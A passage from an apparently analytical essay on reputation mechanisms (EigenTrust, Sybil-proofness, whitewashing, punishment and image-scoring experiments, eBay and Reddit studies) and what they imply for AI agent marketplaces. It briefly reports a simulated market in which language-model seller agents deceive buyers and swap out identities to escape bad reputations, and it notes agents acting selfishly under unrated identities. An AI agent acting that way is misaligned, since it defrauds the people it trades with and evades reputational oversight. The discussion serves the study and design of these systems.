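The same temptation arises when an agent knows it is about to leave the market. Friedman and Resnick exclude this case from their model by assuming that players don't know in advance when they will leave. They also point to another model, in which players can sell their names when they leave and so have a reason to maintain a good reputation until then.

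Another remedy limits the size of the deal. Ramji and colleagues describe an earlier scheme for online markets that treats a sale as risky if it is larger than the amount of trust connecting buyer and seller through past payments. A seller with a history of $1 sales then can't immediately take a $1,000 order. The seller can still build up to one, but the fraud has to earn enough to justify building the larger history.

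### EigenTrust

None of these remedies stops a group of liars from praising one another. EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, tries to prevent this by giving more weight to raters who are themselves well rated. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* describes it as PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, applied to trust values.

Each agent divides one unit of trust among the agents it has dealt with, in proportion to how well those dealings went. This keeps an agent from gaining influence by handing out more praise. Take three agents that divide their trust like this:

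| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From A** | – | ½ | ½ |
| **From B** | 1 | – | 0 |
| **From C** | ½ | ½ | – |

All three agents start with a score of 1/3. At each step, every agent passes on its current score in these proportions, and its new score is the total it receives. In the first step, A gets all of B's score and half of C's, for a total of 0.50. B gets half of A's and half of C's, for a total of 0.33. C gets half of A's, which is 0.17.

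| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one step | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| After two steps | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| After three steps | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| In the long run | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Now suppose B and C collude by giving all their trust to each other, while A still gives half of its trust to each of them. After one step, A has a score of 0 and the colluders have 0.5 each. A's conduct hasn't changed, but its score falls because the pair receives its trust and gives none back.

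EigenTrust's defence is a set of agents that the designers trust from the start. Suppose A is one of them, and at each step 20% of the total score goes to A while the other 80% follows the ratings. Without collusion, A would score 0.51, B 0.29 and C 0.20. If B and C collude, A scores only 0.20 and they score 0.40 each. A passes 0.16 to the pair at each step, and they multiply it by five by circulating it between themselves.

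The defence works fully only if A gives the colluders no trust at all, in which case their scores fall to zero. The colluders would therefore benefit from earning some trust through a few honest deals with A. Somebody also has to choose the pre-trusted agents, which is why Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, don't regard EigenTrust as fully distributed.

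### Which reputation functions can resist Sybils

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, so the problem isn't limited to EigenTrust. Such a function turns a fixed network of trust values into scores that depend only on the pattern of trust, not on which agent holds which position in it. The proof assumes that an attacker can add identities and arrange the trust among them as it likes, but can't create trust from honest agents.

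To see why, suppose an attacker copies the entire network using fake identities. The copy has the same pattern of trust as the original, so a symmetric function must give the fake version of the top-rated agent the same score as the real one. According to Loiseau, the result holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

To stop an attacker from getting a higher score through fake identities, a reputation system can measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer. The max-flow method, for example, treats each trust value as the capacity of a pipe and scores an agent by how much can flow to it from the buyer. If honest agents trust only the attacker's main identity, any flow to its fakes must pass through that identity, so no fake can score higher than the main identity already did.

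Stannat and colleagues say that max-flow also protects the ranking of agents, but Loiseau says it doesn't. A small example supports Loiseau, at least where agents can withdraw trust. Suppose the buyer trusts X by 2 and Y by 1, and X trusts Y by 2. X then scores 2 and Y scores 3. If X withdraws its trust in Y, Y's score drops to 1 and X ranks above Y, although X's own score is still 2.

Loiseau also lists PathRank, which ranks agents by their shortest path of trust from the starting point, as safe against this. If Y's shortest path runs through X, then X is closer to the start and already ranks above Y, so X gains no rank by breaking the path.

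Stannat and colleagues also object that looking at one identity at a time is too lenient. Under max-flow, an attacker with a score of 2 can create a hundred fake identities that score 2 each. If honest agents do work for anyone with that score, the attacker can collect a hundred times as much work for the same initial contribution.

In the theory of cooperation, observers who keep separate opinions gradually stop agreeing about who is good. A single public score avoids this, but if it is symmetric, meaning that it treats all agents alike, it is open to Sybil attacks, in which one agent creates many fake identities. A public score can be asymmetric, as in EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents, but then everyone depends on whoever chose those agents.

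### When identities and text are almost free

The theory of whitewashing and Sybil attacks applies to software agents with little change, because it already assumes that new identities are free or nearly free. In the illustration at the start, if language models reduce the cost of faking from 0.2 to zero, the required chance of detection rises only from 16% to 20%. But if easily replaced identities reduce the penalty from 5 to 0.5, faking costs at most 0.7, including the penalty, and beats honest work even if detection is certain. In this example, easily replaced identities are much more damaging than easily generated text, although such text can also make fakes harder to detect.

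*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) combines the two in a simulated used-car market of language-model agents. One operator runs several seller identities that advertise poor cars as good ones, each in its own writing style. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When an identity falls below 0.3, the operator retires it and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8 with no penalty for being new.

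Fraudulent sellers took less than 5% of revenue when they held three of the twelve seller identities, and 10–17% when they held nine. Buyers became more suspicious, but this also reduced bids from about ten per step to six.

Dues may also cause larger losses among software agents, because honest ones can be short-lived. In Friedman and Resnick's formula, the loss is 0.5% of the full-cooperation payoff if 1% of players leave each round, and 11% if 20% do. An operator that starts a new agent for each job would pay dues every time.

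Paying outsiders still costs an attacker money. Ramji and colleagues use this in their ratings, which trace trust from the suppliers a buyer already pays, through those suppliers' other customers, to new sellers. In simulated attacks, manipulating their best-performing version cost 20% of what the targeted buyers spent, compared with 0.9% for a method that counts shared customers. But their proofs assume that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing suppliers. A seller can get around this by doing honest work until it becomes a trusted supplier, then promoting its other identities.

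Each operator could also be required to use one record for all its agents. If an operator runs a hundred agents, each with future business worth 8, a fraud by one of them then puts 800 at risk instead of 8. But one successful false report would also damage all hundred.

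## Controlled experiments with people

Economists and biologists have tested much of this theory by paying volunteers to play the donation game and similar games. In a laboratory, they can add a single signal, such as a public record of who helped, a fine or a vote to expel, and leave the rest of the game unchanged. They can then remove the signal to see whether people stay more cooperative without it. Because everyone plays for money, they can also check whether a group is better off after subtracting the money its sanctions destroyed.

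### Rewarding a good record

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports a game based on Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, played by 79 Swiss students in eight groups. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes the design. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. A donor could give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient got 4. Students played under pseudonyms, knew that recipients couldn't repay them, and saw every earlier choice the recipient had made as a donor. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a better average record of giving than those who got nothing.

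Donors knew nothing about the recipient except the record, so the experiment isolates the record as a signal. It shows whom people helped, but not whether the records made them help more, which would take a comparison with groups that had no records.

In *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, Russell and colleagues (2020) replicated the finding in London with 60 people, who could give up £0.50 so that someone else got £2. Recipients who got money scored 0.92 points above their group's average for that round, and those who were refused scored 0.46 points below it. Russell and colleagues also found nine earlier experiments that used the same basic game, all with the same central result, although five of them shared authors with the original.

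The effect was inconsistent, though, as donors often refused generous players and gave to stingy ones. In a second analysis, it was statistically significant only after Russell and colleagues left out the 11 people who had always or never given.

It is also unclear whether giving raised people's earnings. A giver in the London game recovers the cost of a gift if it later brings them an extra quarter of a gift. Russell and colleagues report that the people who earned most had given least, and suggest that twelve rounds were too few for givers to benefit. But the computer assigned the roles at random, so someone who was often a donor had more chances to give and fewer to receive, which alone would make givers poorer. A player's final score, which depends less on the number of turns as donor, had no significant relation to income.

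Donors in these games have a reputation of their own to protect, so rewarding a generous player may be self-interest. *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues, 2001) compared direct reciprocity, where people reward whoever treated them well, with indirect reciprocity, where they reward someone else. It built on a trust game, in which one person sends money, the amount grows before it arrives, and the receiver decides how much to pass on. People have little strategic reason to reciprocate in this and similar experiments, and *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* describes the results as "generally not conclusive". The evidence for indirect reciprocity is much better in repeated games, where people have something to gain from it.

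### Do people forgive a justified refusal?

In theory, observers should not mark an agent down for refusing to help a known cheat. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people follow that rule. Each of their 23 groups had six ordinary participants and a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told never to help. The others eventually had to decide whether to help this person, and usually had good reason to refuse.

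Later donors punished these justified refusals almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than the standing rule predicts. The participants seem to have expected this, because they made up for refusing the cheat by refusing other people less. About half of the groups were also told whom each recipient had earlier refused. The extra information made no obvious difference, probably because everyone had watched all the interactions.

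Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To judge one refusal, an observer has to know whether the person refused was in good standing, which may depend on whether that person's own last refusal was justified, and so on back through earlier refusals. A single gap in the record can make the judgement impossible. With image scoring, an observer who has missed a few acts will still score a person whose full record adds up to +15 well above zero.

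I wouldn't say that this settles what people do, and the literature doesn't agree on it.

Milinski cites a 2005 experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels as having results similar to his own, while Russell and colleagues cite it as evidence for standing. At the least, a community can penalise members who refuse to deal with cheats even when it sees the facts.

### When the record stops counting

Players in a public goods game usually cooperate a fair amount at first, then less as the game goes on. *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’* (Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck, 2002) tested whether a reputation that mattered elsewhere could prevent this decline. Semmann gives the details in *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003). In each public goods round, six students could each put 2.50 German marks into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the six. Each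 contribution returned 0.83 marks to the contributor, a loss of 1.67, but made the group as a whole 2.50 marks richer.

The 114 students formed 19 groups. Ten groups alternated public goods rounds with rounds of the donation game, in which a donor gave up 2.50 marks so that a recipient got 4. The other nine played eight public goods rounds in a row before any donation rounds. Everyone kept the same pseudonym throughout, and donors saw what the recipient had done in both games.

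Contributions declined as usual in the groups that played the public goods rounds in a row, but did not decline significantly over eight rounds in the groups that alternated these with donation rounds. Students who kept their money in a public goods round were more likely to be refused money in the next donation round, so withholding a contribution could cost them 4 marks.

The last four rounds were all public goods rounds, but the experimenters announced this in only ten of the 19 groups. Contributions fell in those ten and held up in the other nine. Informed and uninformed groups had the same training in cooperation, if it was training, but differed in what they expected. This is what the earlier discussion of AI agents called foresight. Eight or sixteen rounds of feedback hadn't produced a habit of contributing that lasted once people stopped expecting a later reward for it.

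The alternating groups also earned more from their first eight public goods rounds, and nobody had to pay to make the others contribute. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of alternating because it leaves out the donation rounds, where each refusal to donate cost the group 1.50 marks in forgone gains.

In *Strategic investment in reputation*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) tested whether people contribute in order to build a reputation. They gave each of 120 students two pseudonyms. One appeared in both games, so donors could see what its owner had contributed. The other appeared only in public goods rounds, so contributions made under it had no effect outside those rounds. The students always knew which name they were using, and they contributed much more under the name that donors could recognise. Half of the groups used the recognisable name first and half used it second,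 so the order of play doesn't explain the difference.

So the same people cooperated under one name and acted selfishly under the other in the same session. An operator that gives an agent a second, unrated identity should expect similar behavior if the agent predicts the consequences of its actions as well as these students did.

### Buying a reputation with the wrong currency

Another experiment in Semmann's dissertation shows how poorly a signal can reflect what it is supposed to measure. In each of 12 groups, six students and one secretly instructed player played 16 rounds. After deciding whether to help another player, everyone decided, in view of the group, whether to give 2.50 marks to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. Six of the instructed players always gave to UNICEF and six never did, but all 12 treated the other players the same way.

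Players who always gave to UNICEF received 12.80 marks more from the other players. In a surprise vote for a student representative, they got eight votes and those who never gave got three. The group rewarded charity as if it were a sign of a good partner, but among the ordinary students, giving to UNICEF was not significantly correlated with giving to other players.

Donating publicly lost money, since sixteen donations came to 40 marks and only about a third of that came back. If a cheaper public gesture had had the same effect, it would have been worth faking. Milinski adds that students gave much less in control groups where donations stayed private.

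Reputations also carried over from one group to another. Semmann had students play public goods rounds with one set of people and donation rounds with a partly different set. Donors treated a refusal to contribute the same way whether it happened in their own public goods group or another. This is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to keep their reputation records when they move between marketplaces, although misleading records would carry over just as well.

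Most of these groups had six members, but Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) made the same mechanism work in much larger ones. People played a public goods game with the whole group, then a Prisoner's Dilemma with only their two neighbours. When they could see what their neighbours had contributed, they cooperated less with those who had contributed little, and people kept contributing to the large group. Without that information, contributions declined sharply. In a second experiment, the method sustained contributions in a game with 1,000 people.

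### A sign-up sheet by the mailboxes

*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (Yoeli et al., 2013) describes the largest field test, which took place in California. The researchers worked with an electricity company that wanted volunteers for a device that limits their air conditioning when the grid is close to a blackout. Residents signed up on a sheet in a shared area, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, and others for a code that only the company could match to a person.

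The table shows the share of residents who signed up.

| Residents | Code only | Name visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone in the main comparison (1,408)** | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| **Mailing without the public-good appeal (1,005)** | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Making names visible nearly tripled participation. The company's previous policy, a $25 payment, raised it by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues calculate that the company would have had to pay $174 to match the effect of visible names, but this assumes that the effect of a payment grows in proportion to its size.

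Visibility had a clear effect on owners and people in apartment buildings, but no significant effect on renters or people in separate houses. Yoeli and colleagues had predicted this, because people who share hallways for years have more reason to care what their neighbours think. Owners and renters also differ in many other ways, but the pattern held after controlling for factors such as ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use.

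The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Yoeli and colleagues expected visibility to matter less if the mailing didn't present the programme as a public good. The difference between the two columns did shrink, but because twice as many people signed up anonymously, while sign-ups under a visible name hardly changed. If reputation were the whole explanation, one would expect visible sign-ups to fall and anonymous ones to stay about the same. The statistical evidence for any difference between the two mailings is also weak (p = 0.098).

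An advantage of this design over the laboratory games is that a resident has to cooperate only once, in front of the neighbours. The device then keeps them cooperating whether or not anybody is watching. Even so, more than nine in ten residents didn't sign up.

Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested whether strangers reward people with a record of helping others. They created member profiles that differed only in their history on a website where people offer each other free services. Members were more likely to agree to a request for a service if the profile making it had a history of providing that service.

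Reputation doesn't automatically increase cooperation. Yoeli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that linked a public goods game to Prisoner's Dilemmas between pairs of players. Linking the games produced high contributions in the United States but had no such benefit with students in Romania, because they didn't sanction those who contributed little.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter studied fines that reduce the earnings of both the person fined and the person who imposes them. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), they let groups of four play ten rounds with fines and ten without. When the groups changed every round, contributions to the public good were two to four times as high with fines as without them. When the groups stayed together, fines raised contributions close to the maximum.

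People in a lasting group may punish others to improve how they behave later. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) removed this motive by making sure that none of their 240 students met the same person twice. Each student had 20 units per round, and every unit contributed gave 0.4 units to each of the four group members. After seeing the contributions, a student could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. More than 80% punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose with punishment and dropped as soon as it was no longer possible.

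Each unit spent on such fines has to raise contributions by almost seven units before the group breaks even. That is because each unit spent makes the group 4 units poorer, while an extra unit in the pool makes it only 0.6 units richer (the four members get 0.4 each and the contributor gives up 1).

Punishment can increase a group's earnings if the threat works and members rarely have to carry it out. In Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, punishment reduced earnings in the early rounds and increased them by the end. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the long games, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't, because contributions stayed high and fines became rare.

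In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues gave pairs of players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the option of costly punishment. This raised cooperation but not average earnings, and the highest earners punished least. Milinski reads the literature as showing that costly punishment usually brings no net gain.

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from social dilemma experiments. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards raised it by 0.51. Both effects are substantial, but neither number includes the cost of the incentives, so measuring only cooperation overstates the benefit of punishment.

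*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger experiment, which varied 14 features of the game, such as its length and whether players could talk, across 360 versions with about 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. The best single predictor of that effect was whether players could communicate. Whether punishment makes a group better off therefore depends on the setting, so a designer can't assume that a sanction that helps in one setting will help in another.

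Reputation seems to reduce the need for fines. According to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006), players who could both punish and build a reputation punished rarely and targeted the worst free riders. Given the choice, they preferred to have both options. Milinski reports that the combination made cooperation more efficient. But he notes that punishing a free rider, even with good reason, doesn't change the punisher's reputation, so the problem of who will punish remains.

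*Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) reports that people outside the laboratory punished strangers both directly, by confronting them, and indirectly, by withholding help. They confronted offenders less often when they could withhold help instead.

### Disapproval that costs nothing

A downvote doesn't directly take money from anyone. Its closest laboratory equivalent is in *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* by Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003). Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game without sanctions, then ten in which members could assign each other points after seeing the contributions. In some groups, each point reduced the earnings of both the target and the member who assigned it. In others, the points expressed disapproval without changing anyone's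 earnings.

Disapproval alone raised contributions, at first by about as much as fines did, but fines proved more effective over time. Because disapproval points were free, though, groups kept everything they gained from the extra contributions.

This result may apply less to AI agents than to people. A person may dislike disapproval from strangers even when it has no other consequence, but a language-model agent with fixed weights receives the points only as more text. Masclet and colleagues' experiment tested the disapproval that a downvote expresses without the loss of visibility it can cause, and disapproval is the part with the less obvious equivalent in software.

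### Punishing the cooperators

All of these mechanisms depend on people aiming sanctions at the right targets. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. As before, each member received 20 units per round and, in the rounds with punishment, could pay 1 unit to fine another member 3.

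People in every city punished free riders. In some cities they also punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which is called antisocial punishment. It was rare in cities like Boston, Nottingham and Zurich, and common in Athens, Muscat and Samara, among others. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. In the cities with the most antisocial punishment, the option to punish raised contributions little or not at all.

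Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had fined them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors and fine them in the next round. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weaker and where surveys found weaker norms of civic cooperation. This is a correlation across 16 groups of mostly students, so it can't establish cause.

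Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, let people who had been fined retaliate by fining the punisher. This made cooperators less willing to punish and lowered contributions. A platform that lets agents see who downvoted them creates the same opportunity for revenge.

Antisocial punishment matters because a learning system treats every sanction as if it were deserved. If 30% of an agent's downvotes come from competitors and offended free riders, the agent gets less reward for good work and can't tell why from the vote count. Punishment worked in some cities and not in others under the same rules and stakes, because the participants differed.

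### Expulsion, cut ties and gossip

Exclusion works better than fines in most experiments, at least while the group can see what everyone did. In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let groups of 16 vote on whom to expel. Members expelled by a majority kept playing in a separate group, with half as much money to invest per round. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what members had, and earnings were significantly higher than in groups without a vote.

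Expulsion has an advantage over fines because the group doesn't have to keep paying for it. Expelled members do worse, but few need to be expelled if the rest take the threat seriously. Expulsion also requires a majority vote, so one vengeful member can't throw anybody out.

People can also exclude each other without a vote. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) placed 785 online participants in networks. In each round, a participant either helped all neighbours, giving up 50 units for each so that the neighbour got 100, or helped none of them. Participants therefore couldn't refuse one bad neighbour without also refusing the good ones.

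In some networks, participants could regularly change their connections. Either person could end a connection, but both had to agree to start one. Cooperation stayed stable only where people could make these changes often. It declined in networks that never changed, in those that the experimenters reshuffled at random, and in those where people got few chances to change partners. The decline in the randomly reshuffled networks shows that turnover by itself doesn't help. People need frequent chances to choose their partners.

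People need gossip to learn about a stranger whose conduct they haven't seen. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), 216 participants played a series of public goods games in groups of four, with new partners each time. Participants could send a note about a former partner to that person's next group. In one version of the game, the new group could also vote to exclude someone before playing.

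Participants readily passed on information, and groups used it to exclude people who had been selfish. With fewer free riders, the remaining members could contribute more safely. People who returned after being excluded cooperated about as much as those who had never been excluded. But their groups could still gossip about them and exclude them again, so their improvement may have been no deeper than that of the students with two names.

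## Evidence from human online platforms

The laboratory games had small groups and stakes of a few francs or marks. Platforms such as Reddit and eBay have records of what happens after votes, ratings and bans among millions of users, but these records mostly contain scores, and a change in scores isn't always a change in conduct. If an author's next comment gets fewer upvotes after a bad reception, the author may have written a worse comment, or readers may have judged an equally good one more harshly.

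### How one vote attracts others

A score can rise without any change in conduct. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a social news site to randomly give new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Because the assignment was random, the groups didn't differ in quality, so any later difference had to come from the readers.

When researchers upvoted a comment, the next reader was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher than that of untouched comments. Readers tended to correct the researchers' downvotes instead of adding to them.

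The main uncertainty is why this happened. The effect varied by topic, and some of it came from more people voting on a site where most votes are upvotes, so the 25% doesn't only reflect changed opinions. A similar effect appeared on Reddit, where Carman and colleagues artificially raised the upvote counts of posts, which then collected more upvotes and replies.

An agent that learns from its final scores cannot distinguish the extra 25% from a reward for better writing. The increase also makes an early fake upvote worth more than the single point it adds.

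### Authors after a bad reception

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) tried to separate commenters' conduct from readers' prejudice. They used 42 million comments and 140 million votes from four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart.

They first trained a statistical model on half of the comments to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, without any information about the author. They used this prediction as a measure of the text's quality. They then looked for pairs of authors whose comments had almost exactly the same predicted share, but readers had received one comment well and the other badly. The two authors also needed a similar number of earlier comments and a similar past share of upvotes, and the two comments had to be of similar length. This gave 35,640 pairs on CNN. Finally, they compared the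 predicted quality of each author's next three comments with that of the matched comment.

Authors' writing got worse after a bad reception and didn't consistently change after a good one. They wrote about 30% more often after a bad reception and 20% more often after a good one, while authors who got no feedback wrote about 15% less often. Authors also downvoted others more in the week after a bad reception than in the week before.

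Authors did not write less after being downvoted, so the downvotes do not seem to have acted as a punishment in the reinforcement-learning sense. Many of these authors may have wanted attention, which a downvote also provides. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad comments may work better than voting them down.

"Badly received" is a relative term here, since it covers the lowest quarter of comments with at least ten votes. That quarter included comments with up to 73% upvotes on CNN and up to 96% on Breitbart, so many of them had more upvotes than downvotes.

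Cheng and colleagues considered whether quarrels between users could explain the results. They rejected this as the only explanation because the changes carried over to other discussions and different people voted on different comments by the same author.

Weaknesses in the matching are harder to rule out. The model predicted votes poorly (the average correlation was 0.22), so readers may have seen faults in the badly received comments that the model missed. The pairs are also prone to regression to the mean, in which an unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Before matching, badly received comments had an average predicted share of 0.810 and well-received ones 0.885. The matched comments averaged 0.828, which was better than usual for the first group and worse than usual for the second, so the first group's next comments might have been worse even if nobody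 had voted. Matching on past votes reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Readers' judgements changed as well. On CNN, an author's later comments in the same discussion scored 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from their text. That gap is far larger than the change in the writing, though a better model would probably shrink it. Votes alone would therefore greatly overstate how much worse the authors' writing had become.

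### Authors after praise

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) studied posts in 100 Reddit communities between May and September 2020. It compared users whose posts scored in the top quarter for their community that month with users whose posts scored in the bottom half. The study grouped users by how likely they were to write a high-scoring post, given their earlier posting rate, scores, removals by moderators, account age and the post's wording. Within each group, it measured how much more the successful users changed over the following two weeks than the others did. This difference-in-differences comparison cancels out any fixed difference between the successful users and the others.

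The last column gives Cohen's d, the size of the effect in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

| Outcome after a high-scoring post | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of later posts | +57% | 0.14 |
| Posts per day | +2.2% | 0.04 |
| Posts removed by moderators per day | −2.6% | −0.02 |

The large number in the table is a score. The two outcomes more closely tied to behavior barely changed. Someone who posts once a day would write about one extra post every six weeks, and someone who had ten posts removed would have had 9.7 removed instead. New accounts responded more strongly than old ones on both outcomes.

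Lambert and colleagues interpret the higher scores as evidence of better posts. But readers may have recognised the post's author, or the author may have found a popular subject shortly before the successful post. The comparison can't rule out such changes when they coincide with the praise. Moderators may also be more lenient with popular posts, although studies disagree about this. Nobody knows when authors saw the votes on their posts, which could make the estimates too low.

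*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), found a clearer effect of upvotes on what people wrote. The study used software to detect moral outrage in the text of tweets, so its measure of conduct didn't depend on votes. The data covered 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. People whose outrage had brought them more likes and retweets expressed more of it later. The effect was small, as a doubling of feedback predicted about 2–3% more outrage the next day.

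News events could produce the same pattern, since a scandal makes people angrier and angry tweets more popular. Brady and colleagues therefore ran experiments on a simulated Twitter, where they controlled which tweets got likes. Participants again learned to express outrage when it was rewarded.

Tweeting outrage isn't necessarily gaming, because the people who liked those tweets may have wanted more of them. Users learned from the likes what their audience would reward, which may be very different from what a platform's designers want. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to likes.

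### The price of a good record

A marketplace rating affects income more directly than a vote does. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured this effect by working with a postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 net positive ratings. The dealer paired similar lots, then randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under one of seven new names.

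Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −1% to 19%. The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%.

The main alternative explanation for the premium is that some buyers already knew the dealer. Past customers who had left him feedback accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots sold under his established name and 11% on the others. Some or all of the premium may therefore have come from buyers' personal experience with him rather than from his public rating.

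At the median price of about $15, the premium was $1.23 per lot. A seller who took a buyer's money and sent nothing would gain about as much as the premium on twelve honest sales, so the premium can deter only sellers who expect to make many more sales.

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings. Under these names, 40% of lots sold, compared with 46% under similar names without negatives. With only 35 pairs, the difference could easily be chance. But buyers had good reason to care about negative ratings, because in earlier eBay data, sellers with 5–20 positive ratings and a clean record had problems in 0.7% of sales, while those with one previous neutral or negative rating had problems in 2.5%.

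A bad rating is hardly a sanction if potential partners don't see it. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the negative ratings, because eBay displayed only the net score beside each listing and buyers had to click to see more. Another study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

Since the same dealer shipped every lot, the experiment measures how much a reputation earns a seller, but does not test whether wanting a good reputation makes sellers honest. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%, and further negatives arrived 25% faster than the first had. Sellers also got more negatives than usual just before they left eBay. These patterns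 would be expected if sellers stop trying once their reputation is worth less, or exploit it before leaving. But a business failing for some other reason could produce the same patterns, and the study had no randomised comparison group to rule that out.

### Retaliation

Buyers on eBay used to have good reason to fear retaliation, because each party could rate the other and ratings appeared immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found that when a buyer left an openly negative rating, the seller responded with a negative one 47% of the time.

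Annoyance on both sides over a bad deal would not easily explain the timing of the ratings. When both parties left problematic ratings, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases, usually soon after the buyer's. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

Openly hostile exchanges made up less than 1.2% of cases in which both parties left ratings. The threat of such exchanges did more damage by keeping other buyers from speaking up. Two-thirds of users had 100% positive ratings, although another study estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions.

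Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. Buyers bid for a good, and the seller chose its quality after receiving the money. One group used a copy of eBay's system. A second used blind ratings, which neither party could see until the chance to rate had passed. In a third, buyers could add a detailed rating of the seller that the seller couldn't see or answer.

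| | eBay's old system | Blind ratings | Added seller rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gains from trade, compared with the old system | – | +16% (not significant) | +27% |

Blind ratings and an additional seller rating both made ratings more informative, and sellers delivered better goods when they expected the additional rating. But fewer people left ratings under the blind system, because they could not give a positive rating to get one in return.

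eBay introduced the detailed seller rating in 2007. Among buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating, about 15% still gave a positive rating in public. Sellers retaliated against these buyers only 0.4% of the time, so they evidently couldn't tell who had marked them down. The field data on this change come from a before-and-after comparison, which can't show how much it improved sellers' conduct.

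*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes Airbnb's later test of blind reviews. For a randomly chosen group of users, the site hid each review until both parties had written one. Retaliation decreased and ratings fell slightly, as in the laboratory. Unlike in the laboratory, people wrote more reviews, perhaps because they were curious about what the other party had written. But the more honest reviews didn't noticeably help the market screen out bad hosts or guests.

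### Rating inflation

Ratings can also lose their meaning even when nobody retaliates. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied a large online labour market where the average public rating rose by about one star out of five in roughly a decade. Employers who don't want to hurt a worker give a rating that won't stand out as bad. This raises the average, so the next employer must rate even higher to avoid doing harm.

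Better work doesn't easily explain the rise in public ratings. Filippas and colleagues compared them with private ratings that employers gave the platform about the same kinds of jobs, and these didn't show the same rise. The private ratings started to inflate too when the platform began to publish their averages.

An agent trained on such ratings could see its reward rise every year while its work stayed the same.

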